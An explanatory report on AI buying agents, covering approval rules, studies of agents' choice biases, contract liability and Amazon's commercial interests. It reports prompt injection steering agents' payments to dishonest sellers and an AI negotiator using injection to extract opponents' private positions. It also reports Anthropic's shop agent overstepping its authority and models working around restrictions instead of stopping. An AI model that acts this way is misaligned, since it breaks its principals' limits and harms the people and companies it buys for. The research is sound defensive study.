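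When a company sets limits in advance, finance, legal and security staff can think through each rule together, once and without a deadline. The rule then applies equally to the first purchase and the nine-hundredth, whereas a person approving each request can get tired. But any mistake in the rule is repeated as well. A budget holder who misjudges one request may lose the company $400, while a threshold set at the wrong level can lose that much every day until somebody notices.

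Yanchyshyn prefers setting limits in advance because it is faster. AI tools change from week to week, he told Shao, and "people can't wait three months to get access to the latest one". But pre-authorisation doesn't shorten the security and legal reviews, which take most of that time. The speed matters more when an agent is in the middle of a task, because waiting for approval could take an afternoon when the task itself could take ten minutes. Approving two-cent purchases through x402 one at a time would make no sense.

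The best test of whether a purchase needs a person's approval is whether the company can undo it. Dickson advises keeping a person involved in anything irreversible until the rules have proved reliable. On AWS Marketplace, that mostly means separating pay-as-you-go subscriptions, which a company can cancel by itself, from annual contracts. A purchase that gives a vendor customer data counts as irreversible whatever its price, because the company can't take back data the vendor has already copied. Very large purchases should be treated the same way, and hardly anyone disagrees. Fitzgerald of Vanta told Shao that deals of seven figures or more will always have "a human in the loop".

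With this division, the budget holder might get three requests a day instead of 60 and could spend ten minutes on each. She could also check a random sample of the purchases that went through without her, perhaps one in 20, to see whether the rules still make sense.

Dickson suggests first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and naming one person who is responsible for it. For purchasing, the company should also record what the rule would have approved, while the budget holder still decides every request. If after a month she has refused nothing the rule would have approved, the company can switch it on. If she has refused one in ten of the purchases it would have approved, the rule needs more work, but the company hasn't paid for any of the purchases she refused.

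## How buying agents go wrong, and who bears the loss

A company can test its approval rules for a month, find no fault in them and still lose money on purchases that obey every rule. A buying agent can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A wrong choice within the rules | The agent pays $9.40 for a tub of wipes when another seller offers the same tub for $9 |
| A choice steered by the seller | It picks a dearer brand because the listing calls it a best-seller |
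| A purchase outside the rules | It signs an annual contract although it may buy only month by month |
| A correct purchase of something nobody needed | It finds good design software at a good price for a team that already has some |

Permissions, approval rules and tools such as AWS Greenlight can block the annual contract, but they do little about the other three.

### Wrong choices within the rules

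In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to see how AI agents choose products. It sold eight types of product, from staplers to washing machines, and each page showed eight listings taken from Amazon, arranged in two rows of four.

Agents using the newest models of the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, rarely made mistakes when the researchers specified a brand, colour or budget. They were less reliable when they had to identify the better option without such instructions. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 picked a more expensive one about 9% of the time. In another, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than its otherwise identical rivals, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

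An agent that misses a 1% discount costs the clinic nine cents on a $9 tub of wipes. Bias toward certain positions on the page matters more, because a product's position has nothing to do with its merits. The researchers shuffled the listings and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right, but about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose products in the left-hand column more often. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they showed similar biases when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Amazon's APIs also return lists, so a company's own purchasing agent may well be biased by position too.

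A software update can change these habits. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A company that has tested its buying agent needs to test it again whenever the model changes.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a Mexican meal or a contractor among 300 businesses, each with an agent of its own. The buying agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

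*U = V × F − P*

*V* is how much the customer values having the need met, and *P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price. If a meal usually costs $20, the right meal at $18 scores 40 − 18 = $22, while a $15 meal at a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted scores −$15. An agent therefore gains a few dollars from a bargain but loses far more by failing to check a requirement, and much the same is true when it buys business software.

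GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the simulation gave them the three best-matching businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, more results led to worse choices. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut the customers' total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

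The agents also tended to accept the first offer, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and they rarely chose the third. In such a market, a seller gains more by answering quickly than by improving its product. On AWS Marketplace, this would favour vendors that send automatic private offers within minutes over those whose sales staff reply the next day, possibly with a better price.

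In this simulation, the order of the search results had almost no effect on what the leading models chose, though it had mattered a lot in the mock store. Perhaps it mattered less here because the agents could question the businesses before choosing.

Work from 2026 suggests that the order of options still affects agents, though less than it affects people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely, and a low rank counted against a listing less, but they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make bookings, treats first-offer bias as a test a model must pass before its preferences can be measured, because a model that takes whatever comes first hasn't revealed any.

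A company can reduce the problem with ordinary software. Its purchasing program can wait for at least three offers, show them to the agent in random order, then shuffle them and have the agent choose again. If it picks a different offer the second time, an employee should review the purchase.

A weaker model may also pay more for the same thing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees, without anyone approving individual deals. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had an agent using Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, and in the other two, some people had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. A buyer with an Opus agent paid $2.45 less for the same item on average, or about 12% of the mean price. The people with Haiku agents didn't notice. Their deals scored 4.06 for fairness on a seven-point scale where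 4 is the midpoint, against 4.05 for deals made by Opus.

These were colleagues selling each other ping-pong balls, and an agent on Amazon Business usually buys at a fixed price. But a company that uses a cheap model to negotiate software contracts could lose far more on the contracts than it saves on the model, and nobody would complain.

### Choices steered by the seller

Sellers can make a buying agent more likely to choose their product without lying. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent the market shares from their mock store and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite raised the product's market share by a statistically significant amount in a quarter of cases, once by 23.6 percentage points, and had no clear effect in the rest. A rewritten description may also help the buyer if it adds a true and useful detail.

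In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) estimated the money value of single phrases. They showed a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, then added a phrase to one product and raised its price in steps. The phrase's "price-equivalent" is the smallest premium at which the share of trials where the model chooses that product falls to one half.

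Across seven models and 113,472 trials, six phrases or combinations each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price premium that would cancel their advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the highest premium, an agent would be as likely to choose a $10.93 tub of wipes with the right sentence in its listing as a $9 tub without it.

Some of the phrases carry information, and a sensible buyer might pay a little extra for a product that really is "chosen by over 10,000 customers". A preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is harder to defend because both state the same fact, yet this difference in wording produced one of the largest premiums. The study's main model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for the models companies use now.

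Newer models seem better at resisting outright dishonesty. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add fake certificates, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors to their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands to the agent in ordinary text, such as an order to always pick this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were not, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business.

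*Toolflation* (2026) describes how AI agents working for sellers of software tools distort the market by spontaneously tailoring their listings to AI buyers. A company can protect itself by removing the sales text before its buying agent sees a listing, leaving only the price, the specifications and perhaps the ratings. The agent then misses some useful details, but an employee can read the full listing for anything expensive.

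### Purchases outside the rules

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, largely eliminated the loss-making weeks.

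Besides upgrading the models, Anthropic gave the agent a customer database, showed it what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most useful changes, but because everything changed at about the same time, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models.

The agent still overstepped its authority. When an employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the agent was ready to agree until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no power to hire anyone.

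A list of forbidden purchases will always have gaps, because no finance department would think to forbid onion contracts. It is safer to list what an agent may buy and block everything else. Anthropic gave the agent no means of payment, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. The experiment therefore shows how the agent made decisions, but not what it would have bought unsupervised.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, in both evaluations and internal use. A company shouldn't assume that a buying agent will stop trying when a purchase is blocked.

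### Purchases nobody needed

One participant in Project Deal went to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase suited his taste and stayed within his budget. The agent had learned about him in an interview of less than ten minutes, which evidently hadn't covered the snowboard he had.

The equivalent mistake in a business is buying a second subscription to software that another department already pays for. An agent is likely to avoid this only if it checks the existing contracts first.

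The way a company words the task can also push an agent towards buying. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested an agent that was told the user wanted a completed purchase and didn't want interruptions. If the agent stopped at a recommendation, it had not completed the task. An engineer in a hurry might write very similar instructions.

The study's safeguard is a second, cheaper model that receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not the instruction to complete the purchase. If it determines that the concern doesn't justify buying, the first agent can only ask the user to confirm. This is sensible because the second model has no task to finish. However, it would still have approved the second snowboard unless someone had mentioned the first.

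Anthropic tried a less successful kind of supervision in Project Vend. It gave its shopkeeping agent an AI manager, called Seymour Cash, to stop the agent from being too generous to customers. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

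Garman's figure of roughly 35% for 1,000 steps at a 0.1% error rate, which Mzekandaba reported, comes from a simple formula. If each step has a chance *p* of going wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* steps contain no mistake is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368*

The figure Garman called the success rate is actually the chance of making no mistakes. At this error rate, 1,000 steps contain one mistake on average, and many mistakes are harmless. An agent that opens the wrong product page can go back, but if it enters the wrong number of users and then accepts the quote, it has spent the company's money.

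Most purchases are also much shorter than 1,000 steps:

| Number of steps | Chance of no mistake at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% |
| 200 | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

A program needs only five commands to buy a product it has found on AWS Marketplace. At five steps per order, a hospital that places 200 small orders a day would run 1,000 steps. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, the hospital should expect an error in about one of those 200 orders each day.

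Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An agent that reads a monthly price as an annual one will probably make the same error on every product priced monthly. Suppose mistakes come in bunches of ten but still average one per 1,000 steps. About 90% of runs would then contain no mistake, but most of the others would contain ten.

Checking after each step changes the result even more. If the check catches 90% of mistakes and the agent corrects them, the remaining error rate is 0.01% per step, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected mistake is about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the check catches 99%, that chance rises to about 99%.

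This works only if the checker catches what the agent missed. Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as the agent it checked, failed to do that. A person, or ordinary software that compares the number of seats with the number of employees, has different weaknesses from a language model. If the company can make only one check, it should come just before the agent accepts the quote, because until then the company owes nothing.

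### Whom an agent's purchase binds

An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so any loss falls on a person or a company.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely settles whether a purchase made by software can be a binding contract. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states to adopt, completed the act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each action. This definition predates today's language models by many years but fits them well. Two such programs can form a contract under the act even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. New York has its own statute, and a federal law also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agents' actions are legally attributable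 to the party concerned.

The act's special rule for errors protects only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, and only if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what arrived, and not have benefited from it. The rule doesn't apply when a company's own agent makes the mistake, because no individual has made an error.

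The company then has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. American courts rarely release a company from a contract because of a mistake that only it made. The company usually has to show that the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. It may still lose if it accepted the risk of the mistake, and a seller would surely argue that a company accepts that risk when it lets an agent buy without supervision.

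If the seller uses software too, perhaps no person on either side knew of the mistake when the contract was made. Singapore's highest court considered this problem in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange had reversed the trades. The court looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known. It found that he hadn't known of any mistake, so the exchange was wrong to reverse the trades. An American court needn't follow this decision, but it suggests that a company might have to honor a faulty buying agent's purchases.

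In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, this one attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. This is close to the American rule on mistakes, but it depends on what the user could have expected of the system rather than what somebody believed at the time.

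AWS's standard customer agreement, too, has long made customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach is the cause. When a customer buys another company's product on AWS Marketplace, the contract for that product is with the seller. Yanchyshyn told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails, which isn't a contract term but fairly summarises these terms.

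### A mistaken $40,000 contract

Suppose a company with 120 employees needs design software for 50 of them. At $80 a seat for a year, that should cost $4,000. Its agent instead requests a quote for 500 seats, accepts it a second later and commits the company to $40,000.

The company has a contract even though no employee saw the quote. The special rule on errors doesn't help the company, because its own program made the mistake. The program also had a chance to correct the mistake after AWS returned the quote and before accepting it.

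The company's best argument depends on what the seller knew. If a salesperson had discussed 50 seats with the design team the week before, the seller should have realised that 500 was wrong. The argument is weaker if the seller's system processed the order automatically and no one at the seller had heard of the company. The UNCITRAL model law would probably lead to the same result in both cases.

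AWS is unlikely to pay if it passed on the order unchanged. The buyer would have a better case if it had asked for 50 seats in Agent Mode and got 500 because the assistant changed the number. But a person has to confirm the purchase in Agent Mode, so AWS could reply that an employee had accepted 500, and its terms also limit what a customer can recover. If a consultancy built the purchasing program and promised that it would check quantities, the buyer might recover something from the consultancy.

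The company most likely owes the full $40,000, which would have paid for its 50 designers' software for ten years. Its best option is probably to call the seller the same day, before anyone has logged in, and ask to cancel or reduce the order. A seller that hopes for a renewal has some reason to agree. Taking back software costs almost nothing, so the seller would give up only money it hadn't expected to earn.

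The other failures lead to somewhat different legal positions:

- **The seller steered the choice.** If its listing included a false security certificate, the company may be able to cancel for misrepresentation. A vague boast about being popular probably wouldn't be enough. Hidden commands to the agent look like fraud, but courts have had little chance to rule on them.
- **The purchase broke the company's rules.** An internal limit of $500 doesn't matter to a seller who had no way of knowing about it. The company gave the agent working credentials, and the seller was entitled to take the order at face value.
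- **Nobody needed the software.** The company has no legal complaint at all.

A few lines of code could have prevented the mistake by refusing any order for more seats than the company has employees.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon owns both stores, runs the assistants that recommend products in them and provides one of the payment methods agents can use. It charges sellers a fee on AWS Marketplace, so it earns money from sales there whichever vendor the customer chooses. If the fee were 3%, AWS would earn $1,200 from the mistaken $40,000 contract and $120 from the correct one.

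Amazon also competes with some of its sellers. A company that asks Agent Mode for a sign-in service might choose Okta, but AWS sells its own, Amazon Cognito. On Amazon Business, other sellers compete with Amazon's retail business and can buy advertising to improve their position.

The buying experiments suggest that a store owner could easily steer agents. Allouah and colleagues attached labels to products at random. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label reduced that to about 8% or 9%. "Overall Pick", an endorsement from the store itself, increased it to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

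The researchers' statistical model also gives the value of the endorsement label in money. The model adds *b* to a product's appeal if it has the label and subtracts *c* × ln(price), so the label can offset a price increase of up to a factor of *e^(b/c)*. For Claude Sonnet 4, *b* was 1.060 and *c* was 1.623, so the factor was 1.92. A tub of wipes with the label would be as attractive at about $17.30 as the same tub without it at $9. The label had much less effect when the researchers told the agents to prioritize price, so a company should include that instruction.

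A store can also instruct its own assistant to favour sponsored products. Wu and colleagues gave 23 models mild operator instructions to do this, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) later tested the same thing on twelve models and looked for a defence. Its most effective user prompt, which asked for a comparison table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on ten open-source models and to zero on two from OpenAI. Agent Mode already produces a comparison table, which may offer some protection, although AWS decides what goes into it.

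None of these experiments tested Amazon's own assistants, so they show that steering is possible, not that Amazon does it. The most serious accusation concerns Amazon's consumer store. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued the company, alleging among other things that its search results favour its own products over better ones. Amazon denies breaking the law. For AWS Marketplace, Amazon's answer is a list of the information Agent Mode uses, but the list doesn't show how the assistant ranks results.

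AWS has good reasons not to bias Agent Mode toward its own products. A large customer may spend millions of dollars a year on computing and could move some of that work to Microsoft or Google, so a few extra sales of Cognito wouldn't be worth losing its trust. A small company has less power over Amazon and fewer people to notice a bias. Either can test for bias by giving Agent Mode and an independent agent the same 20 requests and counting how often each recommends AWS's own products.

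### Outside shopping agents

An independent agent could also compare Amazon with other stores, but Amazon blocks outside shopping agents from its consumer site. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for users, accusing the company of disguising its agent as an ordinary browser.

Amazon says outside agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision about whether to admit them. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in late 2025 that such agents often got prices and delivery estimates wrong, though he expected Amazon to work with some of them eventually. Both points are reasonable, because a store that can't tell agents from people will find fraud harder to spot, and customers tend to blame the store for a wrong delivery date. But Amazon would have a reason to keep the agents out even if they made no mistakes, since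 its advertisements and endorsements are useless to an agent that compares every store.

Amazon's other decisions fit this interest. PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon is listing more products from brands that don't sell on its site, so that shoppers have less need for an outside agent. Yet Bishop's *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (2026) reports that a month earlier Amazon had released a plugin that lets independent sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude. Amazon gains business when an outside agent helps a merchant sell on its site, but may lose some when one shops for a customer.

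Business customers have more freedom here than consumers because their own agents can buy through both stores' APIs. A company's agent can check two other wholesalers for the clinic's wipes before ordering from Amazon. The company should run the comparison in its own program, since neither store has much reason to reveal that a competitor is cheaper.

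## Will companies hand buying to agents sooner than consumers?

Companies have access to both stores' APIs, so they could hand buying to agents before consumers do, but they may not. In a TechRadar opinion article, *Everyone is fighting over the wrong part of agentic commerce*, House (2026) predicts that AI agents will transform business procurement before consumer shopping. Whether he is right will depend partly on what one counts.

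### What "sooner" means

One group adopts agents sooner than another if it is the first to reach a given level of use, such as a tenth of its buyers, orders or spending. Suppose 100 companies place a total of 10,000 orders a year, and 100 households do the same. Five of the companies let agents reorder their supplies, and these agents together place 3,000 orders of $50 each. Twenty of the households each try an agent once, to book a $400 flight.

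| Measure | Companies | Households | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers that used an agent | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | Households |
| Orders that agents placed | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | Companies |
| Money that agents spent | $150,000 of $30 million (0.5%) | $8,000 of $400,000 (2%) | Households |

More household buyers than company buyers use agents, because the count treats someone who tried an agent once the same as someone who uses one every day. Companies place more orders through agents because a few heavy users place so many. But households spend more in total, because the companies' agents buy only cheap things and 20 flights are enough to put household spending ahead.

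What the agent does also matters. A survey may count a purchase as "AI-assisted" whether an agent completed it alone or the shopper only asked a chatbot to compare shoes and then ordered a pair herself. A stricter test is whether the agent can commit to a purchase without a person accepting it. By that test, neither a company that uses Agent Mode's checkout nor a shopper whose assistant fills her cart has handed over its buying to an agent.

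### Repeat orders and written rules

The most common reason for expecting companies to go first is probably that their purchases are easier to specify in advance. A clinic that buys the same wipes every month can tell an agent the brand, the quantity and the highest price it will pay, while a shopper looking for a birthday present often can't say what she wants until she sees it.

But households reorder milk and nappies just as regularly, and many company purchases are not routine reorders like wipes. *What Coupa's Leadership Change Really Exposed About Procurement Technology* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) cites Jason Busch of Spend Matters, which covers procurement software. He says that buying starts out messy, involves several departments and almost never begins inside the software that handles orders and invoices. For example, a department may know that customers keep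 abandoning its website without knowing whether it needs a sign-in service, a faster server or a designer.

Even for wipes, the company's records may be poor. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, warned that fragmented, low-quality procurement data can make AI's output inaccurate. If one department records the wipes as "wipes, disinf., 160 ct" and another records only the supplier's code, an agent may mistake them for two products and order both.

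Companies also have budgets, approval limits and lists of preferred suppliers that they can turn into rules for an agent, while few families have a written purchasing policy. But PwC's *How AI agents are transforming procurement* describes companies whose processes and data are spread across systems with different rules, and adds that "it may not even be clear what the rules are". PwC, which advises companies on such projects, still estimates that agents can partly automate about 80% of the work of receiving and routing requests.

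A shopper needs only one rule, which she can set in seconds, because it covers only her own shopping. A company's policy has to cover everything its staff might ask for. In October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which let a customer register an outside assistant in her Walmart account. She can approve every purchase or let the assistant spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times.

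### Buying on someone else's behalf

Employees who order software spend their company's money, often on something other people need. The company can't watch them, so it relies on controls such as spending limits, purchase orders and audits, and it can apply the same controls to an agent. Consumers who shop for themselves may never have had to explain to anyone what they want, as they would to an agent.

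But the arrangement relies on several people who can refuse an improper order and may lose their jobs for placing one. An agent that picks the supplier, places the order and reports the delivery does jobs that separation of duties gives to different people. The company can switch off a faulty agent, but only after someone notices the fault.

Households also delegate some of their buying. Parents buy for children, and couples share cards. Walmart compares an Agent Profile to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

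Consumers can also start using an agent without asking anyone, an advantage the usual argument leaves out. Meta released its assistant Muse in the United States and Canada in September, and by 21 October people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. In a company, the IT, security, legal and finance departments may each have a say, and some people's jobs will change. Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 chief procurement officers in January and February and found that only 36% were very confident they could redesign roles and processes around AI.

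### The cost of waiting

Yanchyshyn argues for letting agents buy mainly because it saves time. "The most important thing right now in this climate is speed," he told Shao. If an engineer who costs her company $100 an hour waits four hours for permission to use a $50 tool, the wait costs eight times as much as the tool. By contrast, a shopper who waits until the evening to buy shoes loses almost nothing.

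Engineers usually have other work to do while they wait, so the real cost is lower. Security and legal reviews may delay the tool anyway. Yanchyshyn runs the store that would gain from quicker purchases.

Procurement departments have reasons to want help. ProcureAbility, a procurement consultancy, surveyed 160 senior procurement leaders at large companies, as reported in *Procurement leaders face widening gap in resources* (Veloso, 2026). It found that 61% said their companies expected more savings than the year before, and 71% said their teams were moderately or highly short of capacity. Overstretched teams have the most to gain from an agent that handles small orders, but they also have little time to tidy up their product records and write the agent's rules.

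The savings are less certain. According to ORO Labs, which sells procurement software, 75% of chief procurement officers rank cost savings as their first priority, but only 31% have explicitly made AI deployment a priority. One reason may be that AI has so far been less useful for cutting costs than for other work. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 213 procurement executives Gartner surveyed in March and April were getting less value from AI in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas.

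### Accounts, accounting and taste

An agent needs little setup at a company that already buys from Amazon, but the same is true for most people who shop online.

Companies, unlike consumers, also have to record in their accounting system which department bought the wipes and match the order with the invoice. Gartner noted in 2025 that connecting a stand-alone AI product to existing procurement systems is often complex because their technical specifications differ. An agent that orders wipes in seconds saves the clinic little time if a clerk then has to type the order into the ledger.

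Personal taste seems to matter less in business purchasing. Hardly anyone cares which printer paper they use at work, while a shopper may return a shirt because of its buttons. But employees do have favourite software, and a company may have unwritten requirements, such as which wipes are safe for an ultrasound probe.

Negotiated contracts complicate the choice further. If a hospital gets a rebate for buying 10,000 boxes of gloves a year from one supplier, the cheapest box on Amazon may be the wrong one to buy. A family's weekly groceries are easier to choose, because taste is mostly a matter of brands and past orders show which ketchup the family likes.

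### What a mistake costs

Companies can lose more from a single bad purchase, and consumers usually find it easier to return things. A simple formula helps to show how much this matters. Let *s* be the value of the time an agent saves on a purchase, *p* the chance that it makes a mistake a person would have avoided, and *L* the loss from that mistake. On average, letting the agent buy pays off if

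*s > p × L*, which is the same as *p < s / L*.

The ratio *s / L* is therefore the highest error rate at which the agent is still worth using. Here it is for four purchases, with invented amounts:

| Purchase and mistake | Time saved (*s*) | Loss (*L*) | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household groceries, wrong ketchup | $8 | $4 | Any |
| Household flight, wrong day | $10 | $400 | 2.5% |
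| Clinic's wipes, wrong size | $10 | $50 | 20% |
| Company's design software, 500 seats instead of 50 | $200 | $36,000 | 0.6% |

Whether a purchase is suitable for an agent depends more on the size of the possible loss, compared with the time saved, than on whether the buyer is a company. A family could let an agent buy its groceries even if the agent always bought the wrong ketchup. Booking a flight for the family requires a more accurate agent than ordering wipes for a clinic.

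The formula treats every dollar alike, although a family may feel the loss of $400 more than a large company feels the loss of $36,000. It also assumes that the buyer knows *p*. A hospital that places 200 orders a day can estimate its agent's error rate within a few weeks and stop using the agent if the rate is too high, but a family that flies twice a year can't. This is a stronger reason than most of the usual ones to expect companies to adopt agents first, though it applies mainly to companies that place a lot of orders.

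### Purchasing software before AI agents

Companies were ahead of consumers in letting software place orders without a person long before today's language models. Large companies have for decades used electronic data interchange (EDI), which lets two companies' computers exchange business documents in a fixed format. Under X12, the main American standard, a supermarket's computer can send a purchase order (document type 850) to a soap maker, receive a confirmation and a delivery notice, and compare the invoice (type 810) with both before paying. No employee needs to handle the order unless the numbers don't match.

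Another program usually decides when to order. Many such programs use a reorder point, which is the stock level at which it is time to buy more:

*R = d × t + b*

Here *d* is the amount used each week, *t* is the delivery time in weeks and *b* is a reserve. If a clinic uses ten tubs of wipes a week, waits one week for delivery and keeps ten tubs in reserve, it should reorder when it has 10 × 1 + 10 = 20 tubs left. A few lines of code can do this calculation the same way every time. Households have had simpler versions, such as subscriptions and printers that order their own ink.

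To set up electronic data interchange (EDI), the buyer and supplier have to agree on product codes and message formats and then test the connection. That work makes sense for a supplier that gets 500 orders a month from the buyer, but not for one that gets five. If a soap the buyer orders is out of stock, the supplier's computer can report that, but an ordinary reordering program won't search for another soap.

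An AI agent can read a product page or an emailed price list, so it can buy from a seller with no EDI connection. It can also look for a substitute. But its purchases are somewhat less predictable, because its choice may change with the order of the listings or an update to the model.

This weakens the argument from repeat orders. Cheaper software already handles the orders that a company can describe most exactly. Agents can add more on irregular purchases, which are the messy ones Busch describes. Large retailers handed much of their buying to reordering programs years ago, but they may hardly have begun handing it to agents if only language models count as agents.

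Software has also started to negotiate. With EDI, the price typically comes from a contract people negotiated earlier. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to reach more binding deals with suppliers than any human team could manage. A company with 20,000 small suppliers can't send a buyer to each one, so without AI many of these contracts probably wouldn't have been negotiated at all.

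Such agents vary in skill. PYMNTS describes research led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent told that only winning mattered. The overall winner prepared carefully before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Another high performer used prompt injection to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. If a company's agent reveals the highest price it would pay, the supplier has little reason to offer a lower one.

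### What consumers let agents do

Many consumers use AI to decide what to buy, but much less is known about how often they let it make the purchase. PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase*, published in October 2026, reports that 25.8% of the 2,191 American consumers surveyed in August had used AI to discover products in the previous year, up from 22.9% in the June survey. About 23%, or nearly 61 million people, named AI as their main starting point for researching retail purchases online.

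PYMNTS also asked where people had completed their most recent AI-assisted purchase. Amazon was the answer for 59.7%, big-box and department stores for 19.5%, and brands' own websites and apps for 6.3%. PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) describes Amazon's share as growing. Only 2.5% of buyers gave a direct link from the AI tool as their main reason for buying where they did, while 27.5% gave the price or a discount. Many people seem to take a chatbot's advice and then go to a store they already know.

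Amazon tries to keep outside agents off its site, so shoppers or Amazon's own tools presumably completed most of the purchases in its 59.7%. Although the figure is good evidence of where people buy, it is therefore poor evidence that they have stopped making purchases themselves.

The spending figures also don't separate purchases that AI ordered from those where it only compared products. Shoppers who used AI estimated that they had spent an average of $1,039 on AI-assisted purchases over three months, up from $889 in the June survey.

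In a question that came closer to delegation, PYMNTS asked where people would send an autonomous assistant if the item, price, shipping and returns were the same everywhere. The most popular answer, chosen by 40%, was a large marketplace. People may have their agents shop the way they already do.

Walmart's Sparky can prepare an order as well as give advice. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Sparky turned a photographed list into a $64.21 cart, choosing the brand wherever the list didn't name one. The shopper can still swap items, such as the ketchup, before paying.

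Earlier in 2026, about half of the people who use Walmart's app had tried Sparky, its AI shopping agent, and Sparky users' orders were worth roughly 35% more than other customers', according to Briefly's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others*. *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reported that Walmart's figure had risen to 40% by November.

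Sparky's users would probably have had larger baskets anyway, because somebody with a list of 30 groceries has more reason to photograph it for Sparky than somebody who needs batteries. Best's headline credits Sparky with the larger baskets, and it may be partly right, but Walmart can't tell how much of the 40% Sparky caused unless it gave Sparky to customers at random. A large basket also doesn't mean that the shopper has delegated the purchase.

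Some consumer tools can already make purchases. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can buy items at a target price, and the company also promotes a feature called Buy for Me. Outside agents can put groceries in a cart and pay for them, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), but each retailer decides whether to allow them. Claude Duet, which Anthropic released as a preview in October, asks for the user's approval before it buys.

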